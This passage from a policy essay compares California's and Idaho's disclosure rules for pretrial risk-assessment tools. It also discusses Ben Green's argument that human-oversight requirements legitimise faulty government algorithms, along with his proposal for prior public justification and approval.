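California and Idaho emphasize disclosure more. California's Senate Bill 36, passed in 2019, requires pretrial agencies to publish each tool's factors, points and weights, and to validate the tool at least every three years. Anyone who compared successive versions could spot new points, but would also need the recommendation table to know which recommendations those points led to.

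Koepke's comments, written for a coalition of civil rights groups, were about an earlier California law, Senate Bill 10, which voters rejected in 2020 before it took effect. The draft rules required courts to give a risk score "significant weight" without defining the phrase. The coalition warned that courts would use scores inconsistently and argued that California should ban any tool whose maker claimed trade secrecy.

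Idaho came closer to that position in 2019. Its law opens the records used to build and validate a pretrial tool, along with written policies on its use, to public inspection, auditing and testing. Those policies could include the recommendation table. Defendants can review how their own scores were calculated, and nobody can claim trade secrecy to withhold information about the tool from a party in a criminal case. An outsider could therefore discover a change without suing for the rulebook, but would have to think to look, since the law doesn't require courts to announce it.

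### Green's objection to human oversight rules

Many of these laws assume that a person can catch a tool's mistakes. Of the 41 policies Green examined, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that all three approaches fail. Agencies can get around the restrictions by adding a token reviewer. Officials given discretion often override tools in harmful ways, and the policies that call for "meaningful" input don't define the term. Green cites research on police in London, who judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

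His larger worry is that oversight rules make faulty tools acceptable. Allegheny County, for example, defended its child-welfare tool by saying that call workers were willing to use their own discretion. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in sentencing partly because judges could still decide how much weight to give them. If the tool then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who followed it. ICE's claim that its tool only advised officers had much the same effect.

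Green would require an agency to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the tool improves people's decisions. The agency could not use the tool until the public had reviewed this justification and a democratic process had approved it. Tools that violate fundamental rights or are untrustworthy would be rejected, whatever human oversight the agency offered.

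Green's proposal would have forced ICE to produce the validation evidence that Evans and Koulish never received. But the approval comes before adoption, so ICE could have obtained it in 2012 and still removed the release recommendation five years later. The proposal would have prevented that removal only if the approval had covered particular settings and lapsed when ICE changed them.

The evidence on human judgement is also more mixed than Green's summary suggests. He acknowledges the results from Allegheny, and the Dane County judge has since provided another favourable example. These officials had information that the tool lacked and were free to act on it. Green's criticism is fair when an oversight rule guarantees neither condition, but it is a reason to improve the rule.

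Green doesn't want to leave decisions to algorithms, and he accepts that officials need discretion because fixed rules can't anticipate every person's circumstances. Koepke's coalition makes a related legal argument about bail. To detain someone before trial, a court has to find that no conditions of release would reasonably ensure their return or protect the public. A risk score describes how similar people behaved, usually without measuring what supervision or a text-message reminder would have changed. Someone still has to ask the defendant whether he would come back if the court reminded him and listen to his answer.
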